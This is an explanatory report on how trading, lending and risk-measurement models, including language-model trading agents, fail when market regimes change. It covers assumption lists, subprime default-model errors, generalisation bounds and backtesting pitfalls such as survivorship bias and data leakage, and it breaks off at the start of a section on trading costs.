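# Automated financial decisions when markets change: testing trading, credit and risk models, and who pays when they fail

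## What automated financial decision systems do and what a change of regime is

Automated financial decision systems are computer programs that trade securities, approve or refuse loans, or estimate how much a portfolio could lose, with little or no human judgement in each case. Banks, brokers, investment funds and online lenders all use them. Many of these programs use machine learning. They estimate from past records how facts such as recent prices or an applicant's debts relate to a later outcome, such as the next day's price or a missed repayment. This works as long as the relationship still holds for new cases. But economies and markets change, sometimes within days. When interest rates climb after a decade near zero, or investors panic after a calm period in the stock market, a system with years of good results can start to lose money.

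Economists use "regime" to mean a period when the statistical behaviour of a market or economy stays roughly the same, and "regime change" to mean a shift from one regime to another. The cost of a regime change depends heavily on what the system decides and how long it takes to find out that a decision was wrong.

### Trading, lending and risk measurement

A trading system takes in market data such as prices, volumes, other traders' posted orders, and sometimes news or company accounts. It produces a forecast of returns or an order outright, and the decision is what to buy or sell, how much and when. Results take anywhere from seconds, for a high-frequency firm, to months, for a fund that holds shares over several quarters. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of automated traders on cryptocurrency markets, both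 towards the fast end of this range. Programs in one fleet made a decision about every five minutes. Those in the other ran on schedules of 15 minutes to four hours, held a typical position for about two hours, and completed 353 trades in one four-day window. Even when each trade's result arrives quickly, it takes much longer to learn whether the strategy has any edge, because average returns are small next to the day-to-day swings around them.

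The results of a lending system's decisions take much longer to appear. The system uses the application form and the applicant's credit history, usually to estimate a probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a set period, often twelve months. The lender uses that number to approve or refuse the loan and to set its amount and interest rate. Suppose a lender switches to a new model in January 2026 and counts defaults over twelve months. The first complete results, for January's borrowers alone, arrive in January 2027, and by then the lender has made another year of loans with the same model. The lender also never observes whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has no repayment data on the people the model rated most likely to default.

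A risk model uses a firm's current holdings and a history of price movements to estimate how large the losses on those holdings could be. Managers use the estimate to cap what traders may hold and to decide how much capital to keep in reserve. They can compare it with the actual loss each evening, but the estimate is for rare, large losses. A loss that should occur on 1% of days comes up only two or three times in a trading year, so a model that badly understates the danger can look fine through a long calm period.

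### Fixed rules, learned models and language-model agents

The oldest kind of automated decision is a fixed rule that a person wrote down, such as refusing a loan if debt payments exceed 40% of income or selling a position if it falls 10%. In a learned model, a program sets the thresholds and weights by fitting them to past cases. Learned models often predict better because they can use combinations of facts that nobody would think to write into a rule. However, their assumptions are harder to find because they lie in the choice of data. For example, if a default model is fitted only to American loans from 2012 to 2019, its data include no recession, and its output gives no warning of that. Fixed rules also fail in new conditions (a 10% trigger that suits a quiet market will fire on ordinary fluctuations in a volatile one), but a person can identify which number is wrong.

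The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. Under the guidance, model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output, and even an accurate model carries a lot of it if people use the model for the wrong purpose. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because both are novel and changing rapidly, and told banks to set suitable controls for them through their own governance.

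In this setting, agentic AI mostly means agents built on large language models. A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text and can write, follow instructions and operate other software. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, contrasts these agents with conventional trading models, which only forecast prices. An agent repeatedly gathers market information, stores past experience, reasons about what to do, places trades and uses the results in later decisions. Unlike a fixed rule, it has no prewritten response to each situation. It also need not be trained on the firm's own price history, as a learned trading model must be, and its owner can give it instructions in plain English.

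Xia and colleagues argue that agents can adapt to a new regime by drawing on their memory of earlier episodes. Trading data from Barton and colleagues give some reason for doubt. They sorted 6,400 closed positions from June and July 2026 into six groups by market volatility when the agent entered. Volatility in the most volatile group was 5.7 times that in the calmest. Median leverage, the size of the position relative to the money behind it, was five in every group, while the share of positions that ended in a forced closure rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile. The agents' leverage followed a five-step risk setting that users chose when they set the agent up. The data cover one cryptocurrency venue over about seven weeks, mostly with simulated money at live prices, and one family of language model did most of the trading, so a better-designed agent might well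 do better. Still, the result suggests that the system a firm has to judge includes the settings and screens around the model, which may matter more than the model's reasoning.

Agents of this kind reached ordinary investors in 2026. Robinhood (2026), an American retail broker, announced in September that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for AI agents since May, and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day (a use can be a price check as well as an order). Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that the firm was extending agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, and that eToro, Public and Coinbase already let customers connect their own agents. Agent accounts still held little money, just over $250 million of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, or less than 0.1%, according to the Chinese transcript of the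 October earnings call in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies can perform poorly in certain market conditions, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

### Regimes

A regime change is a shift in market behavior that persists, unlike a jump, which is a shock that is over by the next period. Ang and Timmermann (2011), in their research review *Regime Changes and Financial Markets*, take the financial crisis of 2008–2009 as their first example. The average return on stocks, their volatility and how closely they moved together all changed dramatically at the start of the crisis and stayed changed. Some regimes have an identifiable cause. For example, interest rates behaved very differently from 1979 to 1982, when the Federal Reserve targeted the money supply.

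The usual mathematical description lets the parameters of a series depend on a regime, s:

y_t = μ_s + φ_s · y_(t−1) + σ_s · ε_t

Here y_t is the return (or interest rate) in period t, μ_s sets its average level, φ_s is the share of the previous period's value that carries over, σ_s is the volatility and ε_t is random noise. Each regime also has a probability of continuing into the next period. Ang and Timmermann simulated a series with two regimes. The good regime had an average return of 1, a volatility of 1 and a 95% chance of continuing each period. The bad regime had an average return of −2, a volatility of 2 and an 80% chance of continuing. The good regime therefore lasts 20 periods on average and the bad one five.

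They then applied the standard method for inferring the current regime from the data so far. It tracked the true regime quite well, but it missed one important change and at other times raised false alarms. Regimes are harder to tell apart in real data than in that simulation. When Ang and Timmermann fitted two regimes to monthly returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, they found a clear difference in volatility but could not establish one in average return. Their turbulent regime also ran from 1997 to 2003, which includes both the boom in internet shares and the crash, so a regime does not necessarily correspond to good or bad times.

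*Adaptive Regime-Aware Stock Price Prediction Using Autoencoder-Gated Dual Node Transformers* (2026) describes several ways to identify regimes, including cut-offs on the VIX (an index of the volatility that option prices imply for American stocks), regime-switching models like the one above, and clustering methods that group similar periods. These methods may date regimes differently, and the number of regimes is partly a choice. Ang and Timmermann note that researchers often fix the number at two because the statistical tests are hard to carry out.

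For anyone who relies on past data, the most important distinction is probably between regimes that recur and regimes that happen once. Recessions and expansions recur, so a long enough history contains examples of each. A new technology or an irreversible change in the law may create conditions that do not appear in past data, however far back the data go.

### Three kinds of shift

A regime change happens to a market. It can affect a particular model in different ways, and more than one can occur at once.

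In an input shift, the cases that reach the model change while the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For example, a lender might open in a university town and start getting younger applicants. A 23-year-old with given debts and income is as likely to default as before, but the model now has to score many more people like that, and it has seldom done so in the past.

In a relationship shift, often called concept drift in the technical literature, the link between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts changes. The monthly payment on a $300,000 loan over thirty years is about $1,265 at an interest rate of 3% and about $2,000 at 7%. If rates rise that far on variable-rate loans, borrowers with the same income and debt on their application forms default more often. Relationships also shift in trading. *When the Rules Change* (2026) split several years of stock-market data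 into regimes and estimated how strongly foreign investors' buying and selling predicted returns. The coefficient was 3.5 times larger in the crisis regime than in the bull regime. Ang and Timmermann cite work in which stock returns were barely predictable during economic expansions and strongly predictable during recessions. A model fitted to expansions and recessions together would blend the two relationships and fit neither period well.

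In a feedback shift, people or models cause the change by reacting to the models in use. Suppose many banks use similar risk models to limit their holdings. When volatility rises, the models all show more risk and the banks all sell, which lowers prices and raises volatility again. Similar crowding occurred in the fleet of agents that Barton and colleagues ran with real money. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. Historical data are a poor guide to feedback shifts because they come from a market in which the crowd did not yet exist.

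### The measures

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns, usually expressed per year. In *When the Rules Change*, the bull regime has an average daily return of 0.154% and a daily volatility of 0.54%. Dividing the return by the volatility and multiplying by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives about 4.5. The crisis regime's ratio is −0.92. Investors should not expect to achieve a ratio of 4.5, because the method sorts days into regimes partly by their own returns, which places good days in the bull regime after the fact.

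A drawdown is the fall in value from a previous peak. A fund that grows from $100 to $130 and then drops to $91 has a drawdown of 30%, although an investor who invested at the start has lost only 9%.

Discrimination, usually reported as the AUC, is how well a model ranks bad cases above good ones. In lending, the AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The measure also applies to trading. Barton and colleagues could predict from conditions before a trade which positions would end in forced closure with an AUC of 0.78, but their AUC for which positions would hold on to their gains was 0.54, close to chance.

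A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If 1,000 borrowers each have a predicted probability of default of 3%, about 30 should default. In a recession, 60 might default. If every borrower's risk doubles, the ranking of borrowers stays the same and the AUC hardly changes, but every predicted probability is half what it should be. Those low predictions can lose the lender money. On a $10,000 loan where the lender expects to lose 60% of the balance after a default, the expected loss is $180 at a 3% probability of default and $360 at 6%. An interest rate that covers the smaller loss may not cover the larger one.

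Value at Risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. For example, a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 1% level means the portfolio should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. VaR doesn't measure how much larger those losses could be. In backtesting, an unusual cluster of such days is often the first sign that the regime has changed.

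### Where a loss can land

When a system fails, the losses fall most directly on the firm's own capital. A bank that trades for itself or keeps the loans it makes absorbs the losses. A firm that manages other people's money passes investment losses on to its clients, who may then claim against it. Losing money in a bad market is seldom enough for such a claim, so the client generally has to show that the firm broke the agreed mandate, acted carelessly or misled them.

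Regulators can also impose penalties. Under the 2026 guidance, American bank supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination on grounds such as race and sex and entitles applicants to the reasons for a refusal, so a lender can be liable over loans its model led it to refuse. Shareholders of a publicly traded lender or trading firm may sue over what it told them about its models before the share price fell.

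Lawyers use "liability exposure" to mean the total losses, penalties and damages a party may have to bear because of a decision its system made. Contracts can shift much of that exposure to another party in advance. A software vendor may cap what it owes a bank for a faulty model. Finder reviewed the terms for AI agents at five brokerage platforms and found that all five put the risk of bad trades on the customer.

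## Writing down what the system assumes and how each assumption can fail

An assumption list is a short document that the builder of a system writes before running any tests. Each entry names a condition that must hold for results on past data to carry over to live use, explains how that condition could fail, and gives the sign that would reveal the failure. The list has to come first because, after a backtest goes well, people tend to assume that whatever conditions it happened to contain will continue.

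An entry should be specific enough to turn out wrong. "Market conditions stay broadly similar" fits almost any outcome, whereas "fewer than 20% of months are stressed" doesn't. Most trading and lending systems depend on five assumptions. Here they are for two imaginary systems:

| Assumption | A fund that holds shares for about a month | A lender that predicts mortgage defaults |
|---|---|---|
| The future resembles the training period | Fewer than 20% of months are stressed | Borrowers with a given credit score and loan size default as often as they did in 2015–2019 |
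| Cases are independent | Ten years of returns contain enough separate stress episodes to show how common stress is | One default does not make another more likely, given the two borrowers' scores |
| The outcome label keeps its meaning | The return data treat dividends, share splits and failed companies the same way in every year | "Default" means 90 days late in every year and at every loan servicer |
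| The system's own actions do not change the world | The fund's orders are too small to move prices | Brokers and applicants do not change what they report because of the model |
| One can always trade or fund at the quoted price | The fund can sell everything within a day | The lender can sell its loans or renew its borrowing every month |

Some entries will appear on several lists, and the builder should mark them. The US banking agencies' April 2026 guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve) covers this kind of concentration, according to Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2*. A bank's models for credit losses, stress tests, liquidity and capital planning may share assumptions, economic scenarios and vendors. If four models all assume that house prices will fall by no more than 10%, one larger fall undermines all four. The guidance leaves out agentic AI, so a bank that uses a language-model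 agent has to work out the entries itself for now. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026).

### The future resembles the training period

A system's average result on past data mixes its results in every regime, in whatever proportions history supplied. Its expected loss is

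expected loss = q₁·L₁ + q₂·L₂ + …

where q₁ is the share of time the market spends in regime 1 and L₁ is the average loss in that regime. The losses within each regime can change, which is a relationship shift. The shares can also change while every loss within a regime stays the same, and this is easier to miss because nothing about the strategy itself looks different.

Suppose a strategy earns 1% a month in calm markets and loses 4% a month in stressed ones. If a share q of months is stressed, the average monthly return is

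(1 − q)·1% + q·(−4%) = 1% − 5%·q

which is zero when q is 20%. In a history with 10% stressed months, the strategy earned 0.5% a month. In a future with 30% stressed months, it loses 0.5% a month. A $100 million fund that expected to gain $500,000 in an average month would lose $500,000 instead.

Another strategy earns 0.6% in calm months and loses 0.4% in stressed ones. It also averages 0.5% a month over the same history, but it still earns 0.3% a month when 30% of months are stressed, and it breaks even only at 60%. Because both strategies have the same average return, the builder should also report each strategy's return in each regime and the share of stressed months at which it breaks even.

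Results by regime also show when an assumption has failed. If calm months still earn 1% but there are more stressed months than before, the mix has changed. If calm months now earn 0.3%, the relationship that the strategy exploits has probably weakened. A lender can't make this check quickly, because defaults take months to appear. *Models Behaving Badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2021) describes a month in which most lenders sharply reduced or halted their lending, probably because new economic conditions had made their models more likely to be miscalibrated. If so, they responded to the change in the economy without waiting for defaults.

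### Cases are independent

The 10% share of stressed months is an estimate, and how far to trust it depends on the independence assumption. It comes from ten years of data, in which 12 of 120 months were stressed. If the months were independent, the standard error of the estimate would be √(0.1 × 0.9 / 120), or 2.7 percentage points. The break-even share of 20% would be more than three and a half standard errors away, and the strategy would look safe.

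But stressed months come in runs. If a run lasts five months on average, those 12 months came from two or three episodes. For a market that switches between two regimes at fixed rates, persistence multiplies the variance of the estimate by (1 + r)/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between one month's regime and the next. Here r is 0.78 and the multiplier is 8, so the 120 months give only as much information about the share of stressed months as 15 independent months would. The standard error rises to 7.7 points, and 20% is only 1.3 standard errors from the estimate. Daily prices would give the fund about 21 times as many observations but almost no more information about that share, because the number of stress episodes stays the same.

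Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, uses a stricter count because it has to support a guarantee about a whole class of models. The method cuts the data into blocks long enough to be nearly independent and counts them. Longer regimes require longer blocks. In this example the blocks have to be 32 months long, so ten years of data contain three full blocks.

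Loan defaults are linked in a different way, because many borrowers depend on the same economy. If the 1,000 borrowers with a 3% probability of default defaulted independently, the number of defaults each year would have a standard deviation of 5.4 and should fall between about 19 and 41 in 95 years out of 100. The recession count of 60 would be more than five standard deviations above the average of 30, which should practically never happen, yet recessions happen every decade or so.

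Clustered outcomes are therefore the sign that the assumption has failed. Default counts vary from year to year by far more than 5.4, or positions that the fund treated as separate bets all lose money on the same days.

### The outcome label keeps its meaning

The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, as defined by whoever builds the dataset or model. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, count a mortgage as a default if, in its first 24 months, the borrower falls 90 days behind or goes bankrupt, or the lender writes the loan off or starts foreclosure. All of these depend partly on what lenders and courts do. If a lender forecloses sooner, recorded defaults rise without any change in the borrowers. If it grants payment holidays, as many did in the pandemic, recorded defaults fall. The model can still predict the label accurately after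 the label stops tracking the lender's losses.

Missing records can have the same effect without anyone changing a rule. Kiefer and Mayock dropped loans that entered their database more than two months after origination. Those loans probably lacked some months of payment history, and a loan that defaulted in the missing months would look like one that had not defaulted.

Labels also fail when a lender uses a score built by someone else for another purpose. American lenders rely heavily on the FICO score, which ranks people by their chance of a "negative credit event" within two years. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) point out in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that this event can be anything from one missed payment to bankruptcy. Many mortgages run for thirty years, and earlier research they cite found that the score's power to predict mortgage defaults was about a quarter lower over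 three to five years than over two.

One sign that a label's meaning has changed is a sudden shift in the default rate on the date a policy, servicer or computer system changed, with no matching shift in related measures such as payments 30 days late. Another is a change in how often the label leads to a loss. If 40 of every 100 loans that fell 90 days behind used to cost the lender money and now only 15 do, the lender is no longer measuring the same thing.

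### The system's own actions do not change the world

In trading, this assumption fails when a firm's orders move the price or many firms place the same trade at once. It fails more gradually when the people who produce the data adjust to how others use it. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 essay.

At the time, governments compared policies by simulating them in statistical models of the economy. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, writes such a model as

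y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is a random shock and θ is a set of fixed numbers fitted to past data. The numbers in θ summarise how people behave, such as how much of an extra dollar they spend. People choose that behaviour partly in light of the policy they expect, so a new policy rule changes θ, and a model fitted under the old rule gives wrong answers about the new one no matter how well it fitted. In other words, rules estimated under one set of incentives fail under another.

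One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for business investment. Earlier economists had in effect assumed that firms never expected the credit and then believed it was permanent. Firms that expect the credit to come and go have a reason to rush their purchases while it lasts. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as under the earlier assumption, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would shrink the figure somewhat.

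Lucas thought short-term forecasting could still work, because forecasters who keep adjusting their models to recent errors can follow a slow drift in θ. But θ can also change suddenly. If a government announces a temporary rise in income tax, people immediately start spending a larger share of their remaining income. Frequent refitting therefore gives a trading or credit model only partial protection.

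In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) applied the critique to models of mortgage default. They studied subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with recent credit problems, that were issued from 1997 to 2006 and then securitised, meaning pooled by the lender and sold to investors. Their data, described in the 2009 working paper version, came from a vendor that covered over 90% of securitised subprime loans. The share of new subprime loans that were securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

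A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to find out things that don't appear on the form, such as whether the borrower's job is secure or the valuation of the house is inflated. Investors who buy loans can't verify such things, so they pay according to what they can see, mainly the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A lender that plans to sell therefore gains little from collecting the rest, and can profit from loans that look good on paper even when it has reason to doubt them. Interest rates on these loans came to depend much more on what investors could see. The credit score and the loan-to-value ratio explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006.

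Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997–2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of subprime loans on average, and used it to predict how many later loans would default within 24 months. It predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006, and the errors grew over time. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores, borrowers with small down payments and, from 2003, borrowers who had supplied little or no proof of income. A lender would learn most about these borrowers by asking further questions.

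Falling house prices are the obvious rival explanation, and they account for part of the error but not all of it. The working paper gives these average errors, in percentage points of loans that defaulted beyond the prediction:

| Year of loan | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted on all earlier years | Refitted, with actual later house prices added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
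| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The last column is a harsh test of their explanation because it gives the model the later path of house prices, which no lender could have known. Even so, 40% to 60% of the refitted model's error remained. Loans issued up to 2004 also did worse than predicted, even though national house prices did not fall in the two years after they were issued. In a control test on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was still limited, the average error was close to zero. For loans issued after May 2006, the true errors may be larger than the table shows, because the data ended in May 2008 and did not cover a full 24 months.

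The link between interest rates and the two reported variables tightened especially fast after 2000. Investors could have measured this early sign as soon as the loans were issued, up to two years before the defaults appeared, but it would not have shown them how large the losses would be. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on no-documentation loans by about 60% in November 2007, after the market had fallen.

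Kiefer and Mayock doubt that securitisation is the main reason such models fail. They studied mortgages from 2004 to 2016 across the whole range of credit quality and found that both logistic regression (the traditional credit-scoring method, which Rajan and colleagues also used) and machine-learning methods could be very inaccurate on loans from later years, even after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. They argue that the link between what a borrower looks like at application and what later happens to house prices and the household's finances keeps changing. Two borrowers with 5% down payments look the same on the form, but they face very different risks if one buys before a boom and the other before a crash.

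Both explanations could be right. Full-documentation and low-documentation loans were concentrated in much the same postal areas, so house prices probably affected both groups similarly, yet the errors were larger for low-documentation loans. That supports the incentive explanation for the early 2000s. But Kiefer and Mayock's result is more worrying for a lender today, because it means a default model can fail even when lenders behave as before.

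They also differ on whether more data helps. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history may make things worse because it blends periods with different incentives. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of economic conditions generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A longer history probably helps when past conditions return in a different mix and hurts when incentives have changed permanently, so the list of assumptions should record which of these the builder expects.

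### One can always trade or fund at the quoted price

A quoted price is an offer to trade a limited quantity, and whoever made the offer can withdraw it. In stressed markets, dealers tend to offer smaller quantities and widen the gap between their buying and selling prices. A simulation that sells everything at the last quoted price therefore understates losses in stressed months. If getting out of positions in those months costs the strategy above an extra 1%, its loss in each of them rises to 5%, and the share of stressed months at which it breaks even falls from 20% to 16.7%. With 30% stressed months, it loses an average of 0.8% a month instead of 0.5%.

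Borrowed money makes this worse. A fund with $100 million of its own and $200 million in loans holds $300 million of shares, and its lender requires it to put up at least a third of that value itself. If the lender raises the requirement to half, the fund can hold only $200 million. It has to sell $100 million of shares at whatever price buyers will pay that day, even if its forecasts are right.

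The same applies to a business that makes loans in order to sell them. An index based on insurance against default on top-rated subprime securities fell by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007, according to a working paper by Rajan and colleagues. Private mortgage securitisation collapsed around 2008, so even a lender that had judged every borrower correctly would have lost its buyers. Kiefer and Mayock wrote in 2020 that private securitisation had yet to return to any significant level.

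The sign that a trading assumption is failing is a growing gap between the price when the system decides to trade and the price it gets, or a shrinking quantity on offer at the quoted price. For a funding assumption, the sign is a rise in the share of borrowing due within a month, or a request from any lender for more collateral.

### What a bound on the error can promise

A builder might hope to replace some of these judgements with a theorem. A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that a model's error on new cases will not exceed its error on the training cases plus certain allowances. The classical bounds require new cases to come from the same distribution as the training data, so they take the first assumption on the list for granted. Poudel proved a bound that allows the mix of regimes to change:

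future error ≤ training error + allowance for flexibility + allowance for limited data + |p − q|·(D + e)

The allowance for flexibility is larger for models that can fit almost any pattern. The allowance for limited data depends on the number of nearly independent blocks. In the last term, p is the probability that a calm market enters a crisis in the next period, and q is the crisis share of the training data. D measures, from 0 to 1, how much the regimes differ for models of this type. The quantity e is the lowest combined error in the two regimes that any single model of this type could achieve.

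The bound on error holds with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%, and under strict conditions: there are exactly two regimes, the chances of switching between them never change, the market is calm now, and the forecast is for one period ahead. Error means the share of wrong calls, such as predicting a rise before a fall.

Underneath the bound is an exact identity, which is the break-even arithmetic in another form:

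future error − training-mix error = (p − q)·(crisis error − calm error)

The gap is zero if the training data have the right share of crisis months, or if the model does equally well in both regimes. In the ten-year example, a calm month has a 2.2% chance of turning into a stressed one, while 10% of the history is stressed. The month after a calm one is therefore safer than the average month in the data. The bound still adds a penalty, because it uses the size of the mismatch and ignores its direction.

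Poudel also proved a limit that applies to every learning method. If the training data contain only calm periods, two worlds that differ only in how a crisis behaves produce identical data, so no method can distinguish them. In the worse of the two, the model's expected error exceeds the best achievable by at least p·D, however many calm years the builder adds. Once the data include some crisis periods, the worst-case excess shrinks as the number of independent blocks grows.

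In a test on ten share indices from 2000 to 2025, Poudel trained five types of model on eight-year windows to predict the next day's direction and evaluated them on the following two years. When the penalty used the crisis share that actually occurred in those two years, its rank correlation with the size of the gap between future and training-mix error was 0.729. The identity already makes the gap proportional to the difference in crisis shares, so this correlation is weaker support than it appears. When the penalty used only information available at training time, the correlation was 0.084, and its confidence interval included zero. The regimes were easy to tell apart, with a separation score of 0.93 out of 1, but the training window could not be used to predict how much crisis the next two years would contain. The two-year test also goes beyond the theorem, which covers only the next period.

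A bound of this kind can't cover a regime that has never occurred, or a calm regime whose own relationships have changed, as they did in subprime lending. It also counts wrong calls without limiting the money lost on them, so a strategy can be right on 99 days and lose everything on the hundredth. A guarantee that must hold for every plausible value of p has to include the penalty for the worst value, which may make the guarantee too loose to use. A tighter guarantee needs a forecast of p, and in Poudel's test the training data did not yield a useful forecast.

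## Testing a trading model on past data without being misled

Without a theoretical guarantee, a builder has to rely on a backtest, a simulation of how the strategy would have done on past data. Backtests are easy to run, but most of the common mistakes in them raise the simulated return, so a good result is weak evidence until someone has ruled those mistakes out. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with large language models, 75 of which included a trading test. Half of the 75 deducted no trading costs. Only five combined trading costs, a control for leaked information and a count of trials. These shares are approximate because the papers came from one curated collection and language models classified them.

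Testing starts with the choice of assets and the dates of the data, because later corrections can't fix a mistake in either.

### Fix the list of assets as it stood at the time

A test that starts in 2005 should use the companies an investor could have picked in 2005. Using today's S&P 500 instead leaves out companies that have since gone bankrupt and includes ones that were small in 2005 and later grew enough to join the index. This error, called survivorship bias, can be large. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested trading agents on 56 of today's largest American companies. Holding all 56 in equal amounts returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The extra 23 points required no trading skill, because the 56 companies were chosen with the knowledge that they would still be large years later.

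To avoid survivorship bias, the builder needs a record of which companies were in the index on each date, including those that later failed or left the exchange. The simulation also has to include the final loss when one of them fails.

The selection rule can also use later information in less obvious ways. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies and found that one system, FinCon, considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined, a rule nobody could have applied at the start of the test. The CryptoTrade study justified its choice of cryptocurrencies with market values from June 2024, although its main tests used 2023 prices.

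### Keep later information out

Leakage occurs when a model receives information from after the decision date, often because dates were matched carelessly. Wang used 2026 data to test a simple rule that buys a share for one day after a headline reports that the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and bets against the share after a miss or a cut. When the simulation matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 32 basis points a trade (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). When it used the minute of publication and traded at the next morning's opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points a trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed at 4 p.m. The first simulation traded on them at the 4 p.m. price, before they were published.

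Company accounts and economic statistics need the same care because they appear weeks after the period they describe and publishers often revise them. Le Grice (2026), in *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading*, delayed quarterly accounts by 63 trading days, monthly economic data by 21 days and news by one day.

Statistical tests will not find a leak. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, deliberately gave one strategy the next day's returns. Its yearly Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the period used to design strategies and 51.5 in the later period held back for testing, and it passed the correction for multiple trials with a perfect score. Such corrections adjust for good results that arise by chance, and leaked results do not arise by chance. Real leaks are usually much smaller than this one, but a Sharpe ratio in double digits is a good reason to look for one.

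A more direct check for leaks of future data is to pick a cut date, replace every price and headline after it with random ones, and rerun the simulation. If nothing leaks, everything the model received before the cut should stay the same. Wang tested this check by planting 48 leaks. With cuts at fixed points in each period, it missed 12 leaks, all in 2026, because the agents traded only every fifth day and no cut fell on a trading decision. It caught all 48 after the cuts moved to decision days.

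Gencay prevents leaks earlier by letting the agent build strategies only from an approved list of inputs, none of which uses later data. Instructing the model to avoid future information is a much weaker safeguard, because the software may still expose the model to it.

### Leakage through a language model's training data

A language model may have read about the test period during training, so correct dates do not solve the problem. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. It got the direction right 75% of the time, against 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after its training cutoff, the date its training data end, the correlation was 0.25 and not clearly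 different from zero. The correlation for 2022 was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

Recall of this kind can make a backtest look excellent. In *Profit Mirage*, a paper Sury describes in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the best agents lost at least half their performance once the test moved past the cutoff. But recall doesn't always help. Wang found that GPT-5.6 Luna forecast stock moves no better when given the companies' names than when the names were hidden. The size of the effect depends on the model and the task, so a builder has to measure it.

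The usual remedy is to test only on dates after the training cutoff. If the vendor has stated the cutoff correctly, the model was not trained on text about the outcomes. But the remaining history is short and may contain only one market regime. Nobody can use this method to test a 2026 model on the crash of 2020, for example. Results that get worse after the cutoff may also reflect a change in the market rather than the loss of leaked knowledge, as Xu and colleagues point out. The next version of the model will have been trained on text about the same months, so it will need a later test period.

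StockBench tests language-model agents that trade stocks using prices, company accounts and news. Its main test covers only March to June 2025. It also has two tests under other market conditions, but Xu and colleagues found conflicting dates for them, so it's unclear whether the models had already read about those periods.

Other methods allow longer tests. A builder can hide names and dates, though a model may still identify an episode from its pattern. Some researchers train models only on text written before a fixed date. This is the cleanest approach, but it is expensive, and only one of the 75 papers in Zhang's audit used such a model. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) uses a prompt designed to draw out what a model has memorised, then changes how the model generates its answer to reduce the influence of that information.

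Live trading rules out this kind of leakage but not other errors. Barton and colleagues, for example, retracted three of their own earlier results. In 51 of the 75 papers, the test period may overlap the training data, and 50 of those did nothing to control for it.

### Split the data by time

In many machine-learning tasks, researchers shuffle the cases and set some aside for testing. With market data, shuffling can mean that a model trains on Wednesday's data and is then tested on Tuesday's. The builder should train the model on the earliest data, choose its settings on a later stretch and test it once on the latest.

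Le Grice's version has three rounds. The models train on 2015–2021 and are tested on 2022, then train on 2015–2022 and are tested on 2023, then train on 2015–2023 and are tested on 2024. The 2025 data stays unused until the end. Le Grice also deleted the last training day before each boundary, because the outcome for that day is the next day's return, which falls in the following period. A model that predicted returns over 20 days would need a 20-day gap.

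The final stretch of data is no longer a fair test once someone uses it to choose anything about the model. FinMem, a trading agent that gives a language model a layered memory of past events, uses a risk setting chosen because it had the highest return during the test itself. The evaluation also included five runs of the agent and a significance test, but neither corrects for that choice.

### Charge for every trade

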